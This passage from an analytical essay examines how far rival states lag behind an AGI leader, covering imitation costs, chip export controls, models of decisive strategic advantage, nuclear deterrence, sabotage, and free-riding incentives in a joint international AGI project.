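The right measure of a rival's lag depends on what a state hopes to gain by having AGI alone. If it wants to sell AGI, the relevant measure is everyday usefulness, where Kimi K3 was weeks behind. Long, difficult tasks in fields such as cyber operations are more relevant to military superiority, and the gap there was much wider. The ability to speed up AI research may matter most, and the evidence on it is mixed. Kimi K3 matched Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently, which saves researchers time and money. But it did poorly on Epoch AI's hardest mathematics problems, where scaling01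 found it behind a seven-month-old OpenAI model.

### Why following is faster than leading

Even without stealing or distilling anything, a follower can expect to move faster than the leader did, because, as scaling01 notes, the frontier shows everyone else which direction to take. OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024 without publishing its method. About four months later, on January 20, 2025, DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, which scored slightly higher on Epoch AI's index than the smaller of OpenAI's first two. Once OpenAI had shown that the approach worked, rivals could commit researchers and chips to it without fearing that it would fail.

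Knowing which approach works also saves a follower from repeating the leader's failures. Suppose there are five promising ways to improve a model, only one works, and each takes two months to test. A leader that tests them one at a time will need six months on average to find the right one, while a follower that already knows which one works will need two. A follower that knows only that one of the five works still has an advantage, because it will not give up after four failures.

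Published research and shared suppliers also help followers catch up. DeepSeek published the method behind R1, so later followers did not have to rediscover it. Chinese and American laboratories have trained their models on Nvidia chips with much of the same software. A follower therefore gets improvements in chips and software without developing them.

*Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) found the same advantage for imitators in older industries, using data from American firms on 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries. Measured from the start of research to the product's introduction, legal imitation cost on average about 65% as much as the original innovation and took about 70% as long.

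Imitation costs varied widely. In about half the cases, imitation cost either less than 40% or more than 90% of what innovation cost. In about one case in seven, it cost at least as much as innovation, often because the innovator had know-how that the imitator lacked. Patents typically raised the cost of imitation by about 11%, but rivals still imitated about 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

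Mansfield (1985), in *How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?*, asked 100 American firms in 13 industries how long they could keep new technology secret. Rivals generally learned within 12 to 18 months that a firm had decided to develop a major new product or process, and within about a year how the finished innovation worked. The information traveled through employees who changed jobs, conversations between engineers, conferences, suppliers, customers, patent filings and the products themselves. All of these channels exist in AI, though a secret program could close some of them.

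The lag implied by the 70% figure depends on how long the leader's project took and when the follower starts. If a leader takes 12 months to develop a model and the follower starts at its release, the follower will finish 8.4 months later. If leaks let the follower start four months earlier, the lag falls to 4.4 months. For a six-month project, a follower that starts at release would be 4.2 months behind. Most measured lags in AI are in this range, but the agreement is only rough, since Mansfield and his colleagues studied manufacturers rather than AI laboratories, and the imitators in their study did not have to work with far fewer machines than the innovator.

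### Chips as a brake on followers

AI followers often have far fewer chips than the leaders, so they can run fewer experiments and need longer for each large training run, even if they know exactly what to do. American restrictions on chip exports are meant to widen this disadvantage, and in November 2026 the US government closed an important way around them.

Chinese companies had been renting Nvidia chips in data centers outside China. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19 requires licenses for such arrangements. According to Parekh, it applies in Brazil and four Southeast Asian countries (Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore and Thailand), and existing sites have 90 days to obtain a license. Two days before the rule took effect, Nvidia had announced that it was halting all sales to China.

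Moonshot is especially exposed because the vast majority of its Nvidia chips were abroad, and those chips were vital to training Kimi K3. It has already dropped a planned $150 million deal for chips in Indonesia. People familiar with the company told The Business Times that the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or longer if it lost all access to computing power abroad. Tencent also expects to slow down, and said in November that its next model would be late, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

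Less frequent releases lengthen a follower's average lag, even if each new model is no further behind the frontier when it comes out. Suppose that each new Moonshot model is five months behind on the day of its release. If Moonshot releases a model every six months, it matches each American capability between five and 11 months after it appears, depending on the timing of the next release, or after eight months on average. If it releases one every 12 months, the range becomes five to 17 months and the average 11. If conversion takes a year, the longer average lag raises the surviving share from about 0.49 to 0.60, which is above the level at which leaving even a loyal partner becomes worthwhile.

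That assumes each model still arrives only five months behind. If a year's work brought only as much progress as six months' work used to, Moonshot would fall another six months behind every year. But China has several strong developers. When Moonshot releases nothing for a year, DeepSeek or Alibaba may match the American capability first, so China's lag would grow less than any one company's.

Followers can also make up for some of the missing chips. On November 23, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, a model with 750 billion parameters (the numbers that make up the weights), and said a new design lets it match models three or four times its size. Experts told AFP that tighter restrictions also give China a stronger reason to make its own chips (Deccan Chronicle, *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China’s AI Labs*, 2026). This will take time, since Nvidia's chips provide more than 25 times as much AI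 computing power this year as those of Huawei, the leading Chinese supplier. Chip controls may therefore lengthen the lag most over the next few years and less after that.

Controls on chips work only if the countries that make chips and chipmaking machines, or host data centers, cooperate. Several of these countries would be founders of the joint project under Forethought's draft treaty. If the United States left the project to build AGI alone, it would be asking its former partners to help it stay ahead of them as well as of China. They might refuse, or demand a share of the AGI in return.

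### A secret program could stay ahead for longer

These lags are all between models that companies released, most of which they sell. A solo program might show outsiders nothing, which would prevent distillation and also delay fast following, because a rival can't start to imitate an AGI that it doesn't know exists. If a state keeps its AGI secret for six months and a rival then needs seven months to match it, the lag is 13 months instead of seven. With a conversion time of a year, the surviving share rises from 0.44 to 0.66.

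Release dates already hide part of the lead. Some Anthropic employees had access to a version of Mythos Preview on February 24, six weeks before the company announced it. In July, scaling01 thought that OpenAI and Anthropic had probably finished training better models than any they had released, and that Kimi K3 seemed so close partly because the two companies were holding those models back. American laboratories also test their models for safety more thoroughly before release than Chinese laboratories do, and scaling01 guessed that this might hide another month. Chinese laboratories may have unreleased models too, so the gap between each side's best internal models could be longer or shorter than the public one.

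Rivals would have no benchmark scores to measure a secret program's lead with. The state running the program would have the same difficulty with its rivals. If China responded with a secret program of its own, an American government could believe it was a year ahead when the real lead was two months.

A rival government might also catch up faster than companies do. Moonshot, DeepSeek and Alibaba compete for chips and staff, and each pays for its own failed experiments. If the Chinese government thought the United States was close to AGI, it could combine the companies' chips and researchers in a single program and order its spies to concentrate on the American program. The lags of the past three years occurred without any such effort.

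There is also little evidence about the states that would be left behind in a joint project, because nearly all the measurements are of Chinese followers. For comparison, Medium 3, a May 2025 model from the French company Mistral, scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index. American models passed that level between June and September 2024, which puts Mistral about eight to ten and a half months behind. The margin of error is so wide that the true gap could have been two years. If the United States left a joint project, its European partners would probably start much closer than that, because they would have worked on the shared model.

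## Whether a short lead could still be decisive

Most measured lags between American and Chinese models are between two and eight months. The value of a lead that long depends on how it compares with the time a state would need to turn AGI into a decisive advantage, so short lags alone can't settle the question.

AI may also change that ratio. With a lag of seven months and a conversion time of 12 months, the surviving share of the prize is 0.44. If AI made both catching up and conversion ten times as fast, the share would stay at 0.44. But if it made conversion ten times as fast and catching up only twice as fast, the lag would fall to 3.5 months and the conversion time to 1.2 months, and the leader would keep 0.95 of the prize, more than twice as much as before despite the shorter lag.

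*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) uses a similar variable in its game between two states. This variable, the winner's advantage, runs from 0 (no advantage) to 1 (winner takes all). It covers both how much of the winner's progress spills over to the rival and how fast winning turns into military advantage.

### Bostrom's case for one dominant project

Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for a decisive lead in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). According to Katja Grace's summary of the relevant chapter (*Superintelligence 7*, 2014), he found that leaders of past technology projects were usually a few months to a few years ahead of the next project. Whether a lead of that length is decisive depends on how long the takeoff lasts, meaning the period in which AI improves from roughly human level to superintelligence. A few months hardly matter if the takeoff lasts decades, but if it lasts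 weeks, the leader reaches superintelligence before any other project's takeoff has begun.

In a takeoff of moderate speed, a second project may begin its own takeoff before the first has finished. Bostrom argues that the leader could still win decisively, because if progress accelerates, a project that starts just behind can be far less capable when the leader reaches superintelligence. His argument already assumes lags about as short as those in AI today, so finding that lags are short does not refute it.

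In a guest contribution to Grace's summary, the AI researcher Paul Christiano replied that new technologies usually spread, and that a small group with a technical advantage still does research more slowly than the rest of the world. A team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

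His objection is much weaker when applied to a large state. The United States produces about a quarter of the world's output, so it would need to become only about three times as productive to match all other countries combined. Christiano has since agreed that a major power might pull ahead technologically and eventually win a war easily, and that this would take less time if progress were faster.

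Grace adds that even extremely capable AI gives nobody a decisive advantage if many parties control copies of it. A solo program that sold AGI freely around the world could earn a great deal without dominating anyone.

### How much progress fits into a few months

Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that one project could win decisively even if AI improved gradually. He thinks that several times in the last 300 years, the strongest state could have defeated the entire world of 30 years earlier. For example, iron-hulled steamships had made the best fleets of 1850 obsolete by 1860. If AI makes progress 10 to 100 times as fast as it was in the Industrial Revolution, 30 years of progress will take 0.3 to 3 years, and leads of that length are common. He gave at least a 30% chance that a single project could gain a decisive advantage in such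 a world.

By this reasoning, a seven-month lead equals 30 years of progress only if progress is about 51 times as fast as in the Industrial Revolution, and a four-month lead only if it is 90 times as fast. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) suggests that AI could drive a century of technological progress in a few years. If the century of progress took four years, a seven-month lead would be worth about 15 years of ordinary progress, half of what Kokotajlo considered enough.

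Kokotajlo also assumed that a leader could keep its lead while everything sped up. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he later called this a big mistake because he had confused a lead in ideas with a lead in time. He illustrated the difference with two identical cars that enter a highway ramp three seconds apart. The distance between them grows as they accelerate, but the second car stays three seconds behind. If a strong tailwind provides most of the acceleration for both cars, the gap in time shrinks.

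Suppose a leader is 12 months ahead when progress becomes ten times as fast. If each program relies on its own discoveries and both speed up in the same way, the follower stays 12 months behind, and those months now contain ten years' worth of progress at the old pace. If nearly all the extra progress comes from discoveries that everyone can use, the ideas the leader has kept to itself are worth only about five weeks at the new pace.

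A solo program could be close to either case. Today's AI companies benefit greatly from published research and shared suppliers. A state whose own AI systems did most of its research in secret would depend much less on outsiders. Kokotajlo still thinks a decisive advantage would be likely if one company did 30% of the strategically relevant research at the start of a takeoff lasting several years. Espionage and distillation reduce the leader's advantage by spreading its private discoveries to rivals.

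### An 18-month takeoff

Gan's model of competing laboratories gives a timetable on which to test Bostrom's claim about accelerating progress. It covers the 18 months between AI that automates machine learning engineering and AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. Gan measures capability on an index F that runs from 0 to 1 over this period. For the same compute, research is ten times as fast at the end as at the beginning. Growth in compute speeds up research further, doubling its pace every year. With these assumptions, capability after t months satisfies

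10^(−F) = 1 − 0.9 × (2^(t/12) − 1) / (2^1.5 − 1)

The leader reaches the halfway point after about 15 months and covers the second half in three. The table shows how far followers on the same path have come when the leader finishes:

| Follower's lag | Follower's capability (F) | How much its AI speeds up research, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|
| None (the leader) | 1.00 | 10 times |
| 1 month | 0.75 | 5.6 times |
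| 3 months | 0.49 | 3.1 times |
| 7 months | 0.25 | 1.8 times |
| 12 months | 0.10 | 1.3 times |

A follower three months behind is therefore only halfway when the leader finishes. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted that a state at level 30 could dominate one at level 29, but thought it might dominate one at level 15. On this timetable, a three-month lag produces the larger gap.

If the follower stays on the same path, it finishes three months after the leader, so the leader has three months to convert its lead into a lasting advantage. The leader's surviving share is 0.22 if conversion takes a year, 0.63 if it takes three months and 0.95 if it takes one month. An AI better than every human expert might well shorten the conversion time, but Gan's equations give no estimate of it. In the baseline of the two-country version, Gan ends the takeoff period as soon as the first country arrives.

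Like the 18 months, the tenfold speedup is an assumption of the scenario, not an estimate. If research were only three times as fast at the end, the follower three months behind would be 64% of the way through when the leader finished, instead of 49%.

A stolen model also speeds up the thief's research, and the same equations can be used to estimate by how much. Under Gan's assumption that research speed rises with the square root of compute, a follower that starts the takeoff on the same day as the leader but has a fifth of the compute needs about 28 months and finishes ten months late. If it steals the leader's halfway model in month 15, it finishes in month 21, only three months late. But the thief is still only about 65% of the way through when the leader finishes, so a leader that needed just a few weeks to secure its advantage would have enough time.

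### RAND's model of lasting economic dominance

A leader might also gain a lasting advantage more slowly, by growing so much richer than its rivals that they can no longer compete. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for RAND, models this with two economic blocs, a leader and a follower. The model tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI (x), how widely they use it (z), and how much hardware they have to run it. When hardware is plentiful and the initial head start has ended, the first two gaps change as follows:

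dx/dt = λₓx + βz

dz/dt = ρx + λ_z z

The coefficient λₓ covers the diffusion of technology. If it is negative, the follower learns from the leader and the quality gap tends to close. A value of −0.14, for example, halves the gap in about five years. If λₓ is positive, better AI helps the leader build still better AI, and the gap widens by itself. The coefficient β measures how much the leader learns from using its AI, and ρ measures how strongly better AI encourages wider use. Sytsma assumes that λ_z is always negative, so a lead in use alone would fade.

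The lead fades only if λₓ + λ_z is negative and λₓλ_z is greater than βρ. Suppose both λ coefficients are −0.2, so their product is 0.04. The lead then fades if β is 0.1 and ρ is 0.3, because βρ is 0.03, but grows if β and ρ are both 0.9, because βρ is 0.81.

Sytsma distinguishes two main paths to lasting dominance. On the frontier-driven path, AI accelerates its own improvement. On the accumulation-driven path, even if knowledge spreads freely, the leader's higher income pays for more chips and data centers, which allow wider use of AI. That wider use improves the technology and raises income again. A shortage of hardware can then protect the leader, because the poorer follower can't afford to expand as fast.

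To see how often each outcome occurs, Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years with coefficients drawn at random from wide ranges. The leader got a head start of 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The table gives the share of runs in which its income reached 100 times the follower's, depending on how quickly investment responds to higher productivity:

| Head start | 100-fold gap, fast investment | 100-fold gap, slow investment | Lead dies out |
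|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 46% | 39% | 20–24% |
| 6 months | 53% | 45% | 20–22% |
| 12 months | 57% | 46% | 20–21% |
| 24 months | 62% | 58% | 20–22% |

A three-month head start leads to extreme dominance about 70% as often as a two-year one. This supports the view that short leads can be decisive, but the result depends heavily on Sytsma's assumptions about diffusion. The simulations draw λₓ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so the technology gap reinforces itself from the start in about five eighths of them. These runs account for 1,942 of the 2,024 that reached a 100-fold gap. This implies that about 78% of runs with a self-reinforcing gap ended in extreme dominance, compared with about 5% of the rest. If the gap had been self-reinforcing in a quarter of runs instead of five eighths, about 24% of all runs would have ended in extreme dominance instead of 51%.

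The upper limit of 0.50 also depends on how much rivals can copy. Sytsma assumes that automated research makes the leader's software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress matters for the quality of its AI, and that the leader keeps a quarter of the gain after rivals imitate it. If the leader kept only a tenth, the same calculation would give an upper limit of about 0.2.

Extreme dominance also takes a long time in the simulations. In a shorter article, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median time to a 100-fold income gap is about 10 years on the frontier-driven path and 14.5 years on the accumulation-driven path, though some runs take only three years. A state might dominate its rivals with a much smaller gap, or perhaps without becoming much richer. The model covers income but not military power or alliances.

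Followers in the model do better by acting early. In one set of runs, the follower responded once the leader was five times as rich, with measures such as restricting the leader's access to advanced chips. The strongest response prevented a 100-fold gap in 93% of the accumulation-driven cases but only 12% of the frontier-driven ones. If AI accelerates its own improvement, a follower that waits until it is clearly losing will probably act too late.

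### Factories and armies

Dominating other states may require far more than research. Sytsma cites construction times of 2.5 to 6.5 years for a chip factory and 1.25 to 5.5 years for a data center. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite the view that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, such as drones. Since robotics has advanced slowly, a state with superb designs might be unable to make enough weapons before its rivals caught up.

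Kokotajlo's historical comparison has the same weakness. Iron-hulled steamships made older fleets obsolete, but only after someone had built them. A new weapon might take two years to design and four to test, manufacture and learn to use. If AI made the design work 100 times as fast, the whole process would still take just over four years. To finish within a seven-month lead, AI would have to make the other steps about seven times as fast as well.

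*Most Technologies Aren't Races* illustrates the opposite view with a scenario in which America goes to sleep six months behind China and wakes up to find that China has fusion power, nanotechnology and starships. The essay is skeptical of such scenarios because compute often limits progress in AI, and starships would also need factories.

Other routes to dominance need fewer materials. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* proposes comparing routes by what they require and by how long someone would have to control a superintelligence to complete them. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, and biological weapons require a laboratory, but cyberweapons require only a computer. Turning a lead into dominance might therefore take weeks through cyber operations and years through conventional warfare.

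A successful cyberattack doesn't necessarily give a lasting advantage, since the victim can repair its networks and improve its defenses. An attack would matter most if the leader used it against the follower's AI program. Disabling data centers or corrupting training runs could extend a three-month lag to a year, giving the leader time for efforts that take longer than three months.

### Nuclear deterrence

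A state with nuclear weapons can threaten devastating retaliation even if its AI is far behind. To dominate such a state by force, the state leading in AI would have to be confident of destroying or blocking almost its rival's entire arsenal. If the rival had 500 warheads and a surprise attack destroyed 99% of them, the remaining five could still destroy several cities.

AI might weaken this protection. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe how better intelligence could reveal the positions of missiles and submarines, and how autonomous weapons could attack nuclear forces and their command systems very quickly. A state that feared losing its weapons might then launch early, even if the fear was mistaken. But they suggest that undermining an adversary's deterrent would probably take a large and rapid lead in AI. Building and deploying the necessary sensors and weapons could also take years.

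Nuclear deterrence limits a leader's possible gains over China or Russia more than its possible gains over most of its former partners. Of the nine founders in Forethought's draft treaty, only the United States and Britain have nuclear weapons. The threat of retaliation also does little to stop a leader from outgrowing its rivals economically.

### Sabotage when copying fails

A follower that can neither copy the leader nor rely on deterrence may try to stop the leader. *My Takeaways From AI 2027* compares the follower to a country that learns its enemy will have nuclear weapons next year. That country can surrender or try to destroy the enemy's program. The leader is tempted to use its advantage before the follower catches up.

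Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that states should openly threaten to sabotage any rival's attempt to gain sole control of superintelligence, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on data centers. The threat is meant to deter any state from trying. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a post about the proposal, Hendrycks explains that states would compete because superintelligence might give whoever controlled it complete power over the world.

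The threat of sabotage could make leaving a joint project unattractive even if conversion were fast. With the payoffs from the earlier illustration, a lag of seven months and a conversion time of three, a member gets 3.8 by leaving a loyal partner and 3 by staying. If sabotage had a 50% chance of wiping out the lead, and both members got 2 when it did, leaving would be worth 2.9 on average, less than the 3 from staying. Damage from the attack would reduce this further.

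Sabotage is a much more dangerous way to shorten a lead than copying. The victim may retaliate, and a strike on a data center could start a war between nuclear powers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) notes that analysts since Thucydides have seen uneven growth and the resulting shifts in power as a cause of war. Governments might also attack because they wrongly believe a rival is about to finish building AGI.

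A state that can steal its rival's model has less reason to destroy it, so strong security for weights could make sabotage more likely. In AI 2040, a policy roadmap that Kokotajlo discussed on a Lawfare podcast, he and many co-authors have since suggested a less dangerous way to reassure rivals. The United States and China would be highly transparent about their AI research, so that neither feels it has to race.

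### Signs of a long or short conversion time

A member deciding whether to leave doesn't need an exact estimate of the conversion time. Staying with a loyal partner is better as long as the surviving share is below 0.5, which means that conversion must take more than about 1.4 times as long as the lag. For a lag of four months the threshold is just under six months, and for eight months it is just under a year. The table lists evidence that would help show which side of the threshold the world is on:

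| Area | Evidence for a short conversion time | Evidence for a long one |
|---|---|---|
| AI research | New generations of models arrive faster without a matching rise in compute | Automated researchers spend most of their time waiting for chips |
| Cyber operations | AI gains lasting access to well-defended military networks | Defenders with slightly weaker AI find and close the gaps |
| Manufacturing | Robots cut the construction of factories from years to months | Construction times stay about the same |
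| Nuclear forces | AI can track submarines reliably | Submarines and mobile missiles stay hidden |

Faster AI research matters most for the frontier-driven path, and AI models already do part of this research. But the amount of work they do is a poor guide to how much faster research becomes. If programming takes a third of researchers' time and AI eliminates that time, research becomes only 1.5 times as fast. The tenfold speedup in Gan's scenario would require AI to eliminate 90% of the time research takes. The time needed to reach each new level of capability is a better measure, although growth in compute can shorten that too.

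The clearest sign so far that a short lead can quickly become a practical advantage comes from cyber operations. The best American models wrote complete exploits for about half of the browser flaws, while Kimi K3, at most about five months behind, wrote none. This shows how quickly an advantage in capability can appear, but not whether it would last against a well-protected military network.

There is less reason to expect a state to turn its lead into dominance quickly if it needs new factories or large numbers of weapons. A lead of a few months could be enough in that case only if AI shortened construction and production as well as research. A state hoping for a decisive advantage from such a short lead would therefore rely mainly on cyber operations, either to gain that advantage directly or to stop its rivals from catching up.

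## What copying by outsiders does to a joint project

A state can also leave a joint project without trying to build AGI alone. It can stop paying, let the remaining members do the work, and copy the result, which economists call free-riding. Faster copying makes free-riding more attractive, but it also weakens the incentive to leave and build AGI alone.

### Two reasons to leave

Suppose a joint project has several members and would continue if one of them left. Each member gets benefits worth 4 and pays costs of 1, so membership is worth 3, as in the earlier payoff table. A state outside the project pays nothing and gets a share c of the benefits by copying, which is worth 4c. A member therefore does better by leaving and copying when c is above 3/4.

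How much an outsider can copy depends on how far behind it is. A simple assumption is that it gets whatever the leader fails to keep exclusive, so c = 1 − k, where k is the surviving share. A member whose partners are all loyal then has three choices:

| Choice | Payoff | Better than staying when |
|---|---|---|
| Stay and pay | 3 | |
| Leave and build AGI alone | 2 + 2k | k is above 1/2 |
| Leave and copy the project | 4(1 − k) | k is below 1/4 |

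Staying is best only when k is between 1/4 and 1/2. With a conversion time of 12 months, that means a lag of about 3.5 to 8.3 months. Most of the measured lags between American and Chinese models are in this range, though a few of the 2026 estimates are near or below its lower end. If conversion took three months, the range would be about 0.9 to 2.1 months. Nearly all the measured lags would then be above the range, and the main danger would be a member leaving to race.

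The range also depends on how much members give up to belong. If that amount is d instead of 1, staying is best when k is between d/4 and 1 − d/2. Halving d to 0.5 widens the range to between 1.6 and 16.6 months, because both ways of leaving are less attractive when members give up less. At d = 4/3 the range disappears. Members give up more than money. Under Forethought's draft treaty, for example, they would also give up training their own frontier models.

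In the illustration, copying is free, which exaggerates the temptation to free-ride. In the older industries that Mansfield and his colleagues studied, legal imitation cost on average about 65% as much as the original innovation. If nine members each pay 1, the project costs 9, and a state that repeated the work at 65% of that cost would have to pay about 5.9 by itself, more than the benefits are worth. Free-riding is therefore attractive mainly to a state that can copy cheaply, through theft or distillation, and already has enough chips to run what it copies.

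### When the joint project is easier or harder to copy

The analysis so far has used the same lag for outsiders copying a joint project as for those copying a solo program, but the two could differ. A joint project would be harder to copy if it had more chips and better security than any one member could manage, though it might be easier if it had many sites and thousands of staff from different countries.

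Leaving to copy pays when the lag behind the joint project is below 3.5 months, and leaving to build alone pays when the lag behind the solo program is above 8.3 months. The table shows what happens when one lag is a multiple of the other, again with a conversion time of 12 months:

| Outsiders' lag behind the joint project | Lags behind a solo program at which staying is best |
|---|---|
| Three times the lag behind a solo program | 1.2 to 8.3 months |
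| Twice the lag | 1.7 to 8.3 months |
| The same lag | 3.5 to 8.3 months |
| Half the lag | 6.9 to 8.3 months |
| A third of the lag | None |

If outsiders can copy the joint project more than about 2.4 times as fast as they could copy a solo program, members always have a reason to leave. A joint project is most stable when it is hard for outsiders to copy but a solo program run by any member that left would be easy to copy.

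Open publication also gives a project's findings to foreign rivals, as Gan notes. If a joint project published everything, no member could leave with exclusive knowledge, but a state could also get most of the benefit without joining. The European laboratory EFAI, which has promised open science, may have this problem unless its members get something else for their money, such as computing time.

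### Research that leaks between competitors

Since the 1980s, economists have studied companies that can do research together but can also learn from research they did not pay for. They call this unpaid learning a spillover. d’Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988), in *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, model two companies that sell the same product. Each first decides how much research to do, and then how much to produce. Research lowers a company's own unit cost, and a fraction β of it also lowers its rival's. If company 1 does research x₁ and company 2 does x₂, company 1's unit cost is

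A − x₁ − βx₂

Each company also pays γx²/2 for its research, so additional research gets steadily more expensive. The product's price is a − bQ, where Q is the total amount the two companies produce. If each company chooses its research alone, it does

x = (a − A)(2 − β) / (4.5bγ − (2 − β)(1 + β))

If they choose their research together but still compete for customers, each does

x = (a − A)(1 + β) / (4.5bγ − (1 + β)²)

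The second amount is larger when β is above 1/2. The table shows the result when a − A is 100, b is 1 and γ is 2:

| Spillover (β) | Research by each company alone | Research by each company together | Gain in profit from cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 26 | 16 | 7% |
| 0.5 | 22 | 22 | 0% |
| 0.8 | 18 | 31 | 7% |

An extra unit of research by one company changes the other's output by (2β − 1)/3b. When β is below 1/2, this is negative. Research then takes sales from the rival, and the two companies spend more on it than is best for them jointly. When β is above 1/2, research helps the rival, and each company does too little because it ignores that benefit. Cooperation corrects both problems by reducing research in the first case and increasing it in the second.

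States may make similar mistakes, racing too hard if little leaks and leaving the work to one another if a lot does. So more leakage does not always make cooperation more attractive. *On the Prisoner's Dilemma in R&D with Input Spillovers*, by Burr, Knauff and Stepanova, uses a related model in which companies learn from each other's research spending rather than its results, and finds that the incentive to cooperate is greatest when nothing leaks.

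These models compare two companies that cooperate with two that don't. Neither company can stay outside while others continue the joint research, so the models show what cooperation is worth but not whether a member would rather leave and copy the results.

### Who joins when outsiders can learn

*An Analysis of Cooperative Research and Development* (Katz, 1986) also models the decision to join a research group. Each company in an industry first joins or stays out. The members then agree on how to share costs and findings, every company chooses how much research to do, and then they all compete for customers.

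A company's useful knowledge is its own research plus a fraction of everyone else's, and that fraction can be larger between members of a joint project. Suppose nine companies each do one unit of research and share everything as members, so each has nine units of knowledge. A company that leaves and learns a fifth of what the other eight find has 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.6 units. If it learns four fifths, it has 7.4 units, and it no longer pays its share of the group's costs.

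Katz calls a group's size an equilibrium when no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Everyone joins if outsiders learn nothing from the group and a group of all but one company would have more useful knowledge than companies working separately. An industry-wide agreement is more likely to benefit society if companies already learn from each other without one. But outsiders have less reason to join if they keep learning from the group after it forms.

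Katz finds that companies, however many there are, innovate less when they let each other use their inventions for free without sharing research costs, because each company's research helps its competitors and so hurts the company itself. A joint AGI project could have the same problem if each state paid for its own laboratory and gave its findings to the rest. The industry-wide agreements Katz studies also work best where members compete little in the market and the research is basic. These conditions fit an alliance better than a project between the United States and China, which compete for power.

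### Benefits reserved for members

Climate agreements have a harder version of the problem, since a country that doesn't sign still benefits from the cleaner air. *International Environmental Agreements* (Carraro and Siniscalco, 1997) reviews models in which countries first decide whether to sign and then choose their emissions. An agreement is stable if no member would do better by leaving while the others stay, and no outsider would do better by joining.

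In these models some countries usually sign and others free-ride. The game resembles chicken, in which two drivers head toward each other and each wants the other to swerve. Every country would rather free-ride while others sign, but enough sign to avoid the worst outcome. The stable group of signatories is generally small.

A joint AGI project could end up the same way. Suppose nine states share a fixed cost of 9, the benefit to each member stays at 4 however many there are, and outsiders can copy 80% of it. If the project ends, the states race and each gets 2. The table shows what a member gets by staying and by leaving:

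| Members | Cost to each | Payoff for staying | Payoff for leaving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.2 |
| 7 | 1.3 | 2.7 | 3.2 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.0 |

Members leave until only five remain. If one more left, the other four would each get 1.75, less than from a race, and would give up the project, so all five stay. Five states then pay for the project while four copy it, and the copiers do better. Free-riding in this example shrinks the project without ending it, but only because the last five could still afford it and none of the four that left was indispensable.

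Carraro and Siniscalco propose linking the climate agreement to a second agreement whose benefits outsiders can't get. In *R&D Cooperation and the Stability of International Environmental Agreements* (1995), they show that an agreement to cooperate on research can be that second agreement. A country that leaves the climate agreement still gets the cleaner air but loses access to the shared research.

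Suppose a country gains 0.5 by leaving only the climate agreement, and the shared research is worth 1 to each member. If outsiders learn nothing, a country that leaves both agreements loses the full 1, which is more than it gains, so it stays. If outsiders learn more than half of the research, it loses less than 0.5, so it leaves. In the original model, outsiders learn nothing, and Carraro and Siniscalco say the method works when spillovers to outsiders are low.

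If a joint project built AGI more carefully than competing programs would, everyone would be safer, including states that had contributed nothing. The project could reserve access to the AGI itself for members, to give them a reason to stay. But theft and distillation would give outsiders some of that access too, which would weaken that reason.

The members' advantage may also fade as the project grows. Carraro and Siniscalco point out that shared research gives members an edge over outsiders, but that this edge disappears as more countries gain the same technology. Existing members might therefore prefer to keep out some countries that want to join. This would be risky for an AGI project, because a rejected state would have a strong reason to copy the project or start its own.

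### More places to steal from

Forethought lists weaker information security as one drawback of an international project compared with an American one, because more actors are involved. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2025) proposes a partnership between the United States, its allies and private companies. He expects it to be less secure than a purely national project but more secure than a company.

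Belfield presents Klaus Fuchs as the main cautionary example in this debate. Fuchs, a German-born physicist with British citizenship, was perhaps the most important Soviet spy in the Manhattan Project. But several of the other spies were American, as Belfield also notes, so excluding allies would not have stopped the leaks.

The risk of theft grows quickly with membership if every member holds a complete copy of the model. Suppose each copy has a 5% chance of being stolen in a year, independently of the others. The chance of losing at least one is 5% with one copy, 10% with two and 37% with nine. If strict common standards cut the risk at each site to 1%, the chance of losing at least one of nine copies would still be about 9%. The number of copies therefore matters as much as the number of members, and a project can admit nine states without giving each one a copy.

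A larger membership also has an advantage, because a state that joins on good terms has less reason to steal from the project. This depends on whether the state trusts its partners and whether it wants to race. Majewski's *How Do Consortia Organize Collaborative R&D?* describes a similar risk in business, where rivals in a research consortium may do less than their share or secretly take each other's technology. A state could likewise remain a member, use the project's methods in a secret program at home, and leave only when that program was ready.

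The proposals differ on whether China should join. Belfield thinks including an adversary would carry an unacceptably high risk of espionage. Forethought would encourage China to join, though not as a founder. In the illustration, membership on equal terms is worth 3 to an outsider, while copying is worth 2.2 with a seven-month lag and 3.1 with a three-month lag. On those figures, China would have reason to accept membership if copying took seven months, but not if it took three.

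### What a departing member takes with it

A former member knows more than an ordinary outsider because it keeps what its own staff know when it leaves. It falls behind only as the project makes discoveries it can't follow. It can also recognize which of the project's later results matter, and its engineers are used to the same software. If an ordinary outsider is seven months behind, a former member might be only four months behind, which raises the share it can copy from 0.56 to 0.72. At three months the share is 0.78, which is enough to make leaving worthwhile.

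A former member's advantage should fade as methods change and its staff's knowledge goes out of date. Its departure may also slow the project, particularly if it recalls its citizens and hires some of their colleagues. The former member would then be copying a weaker project, and the remaining members would have less to offer each other.

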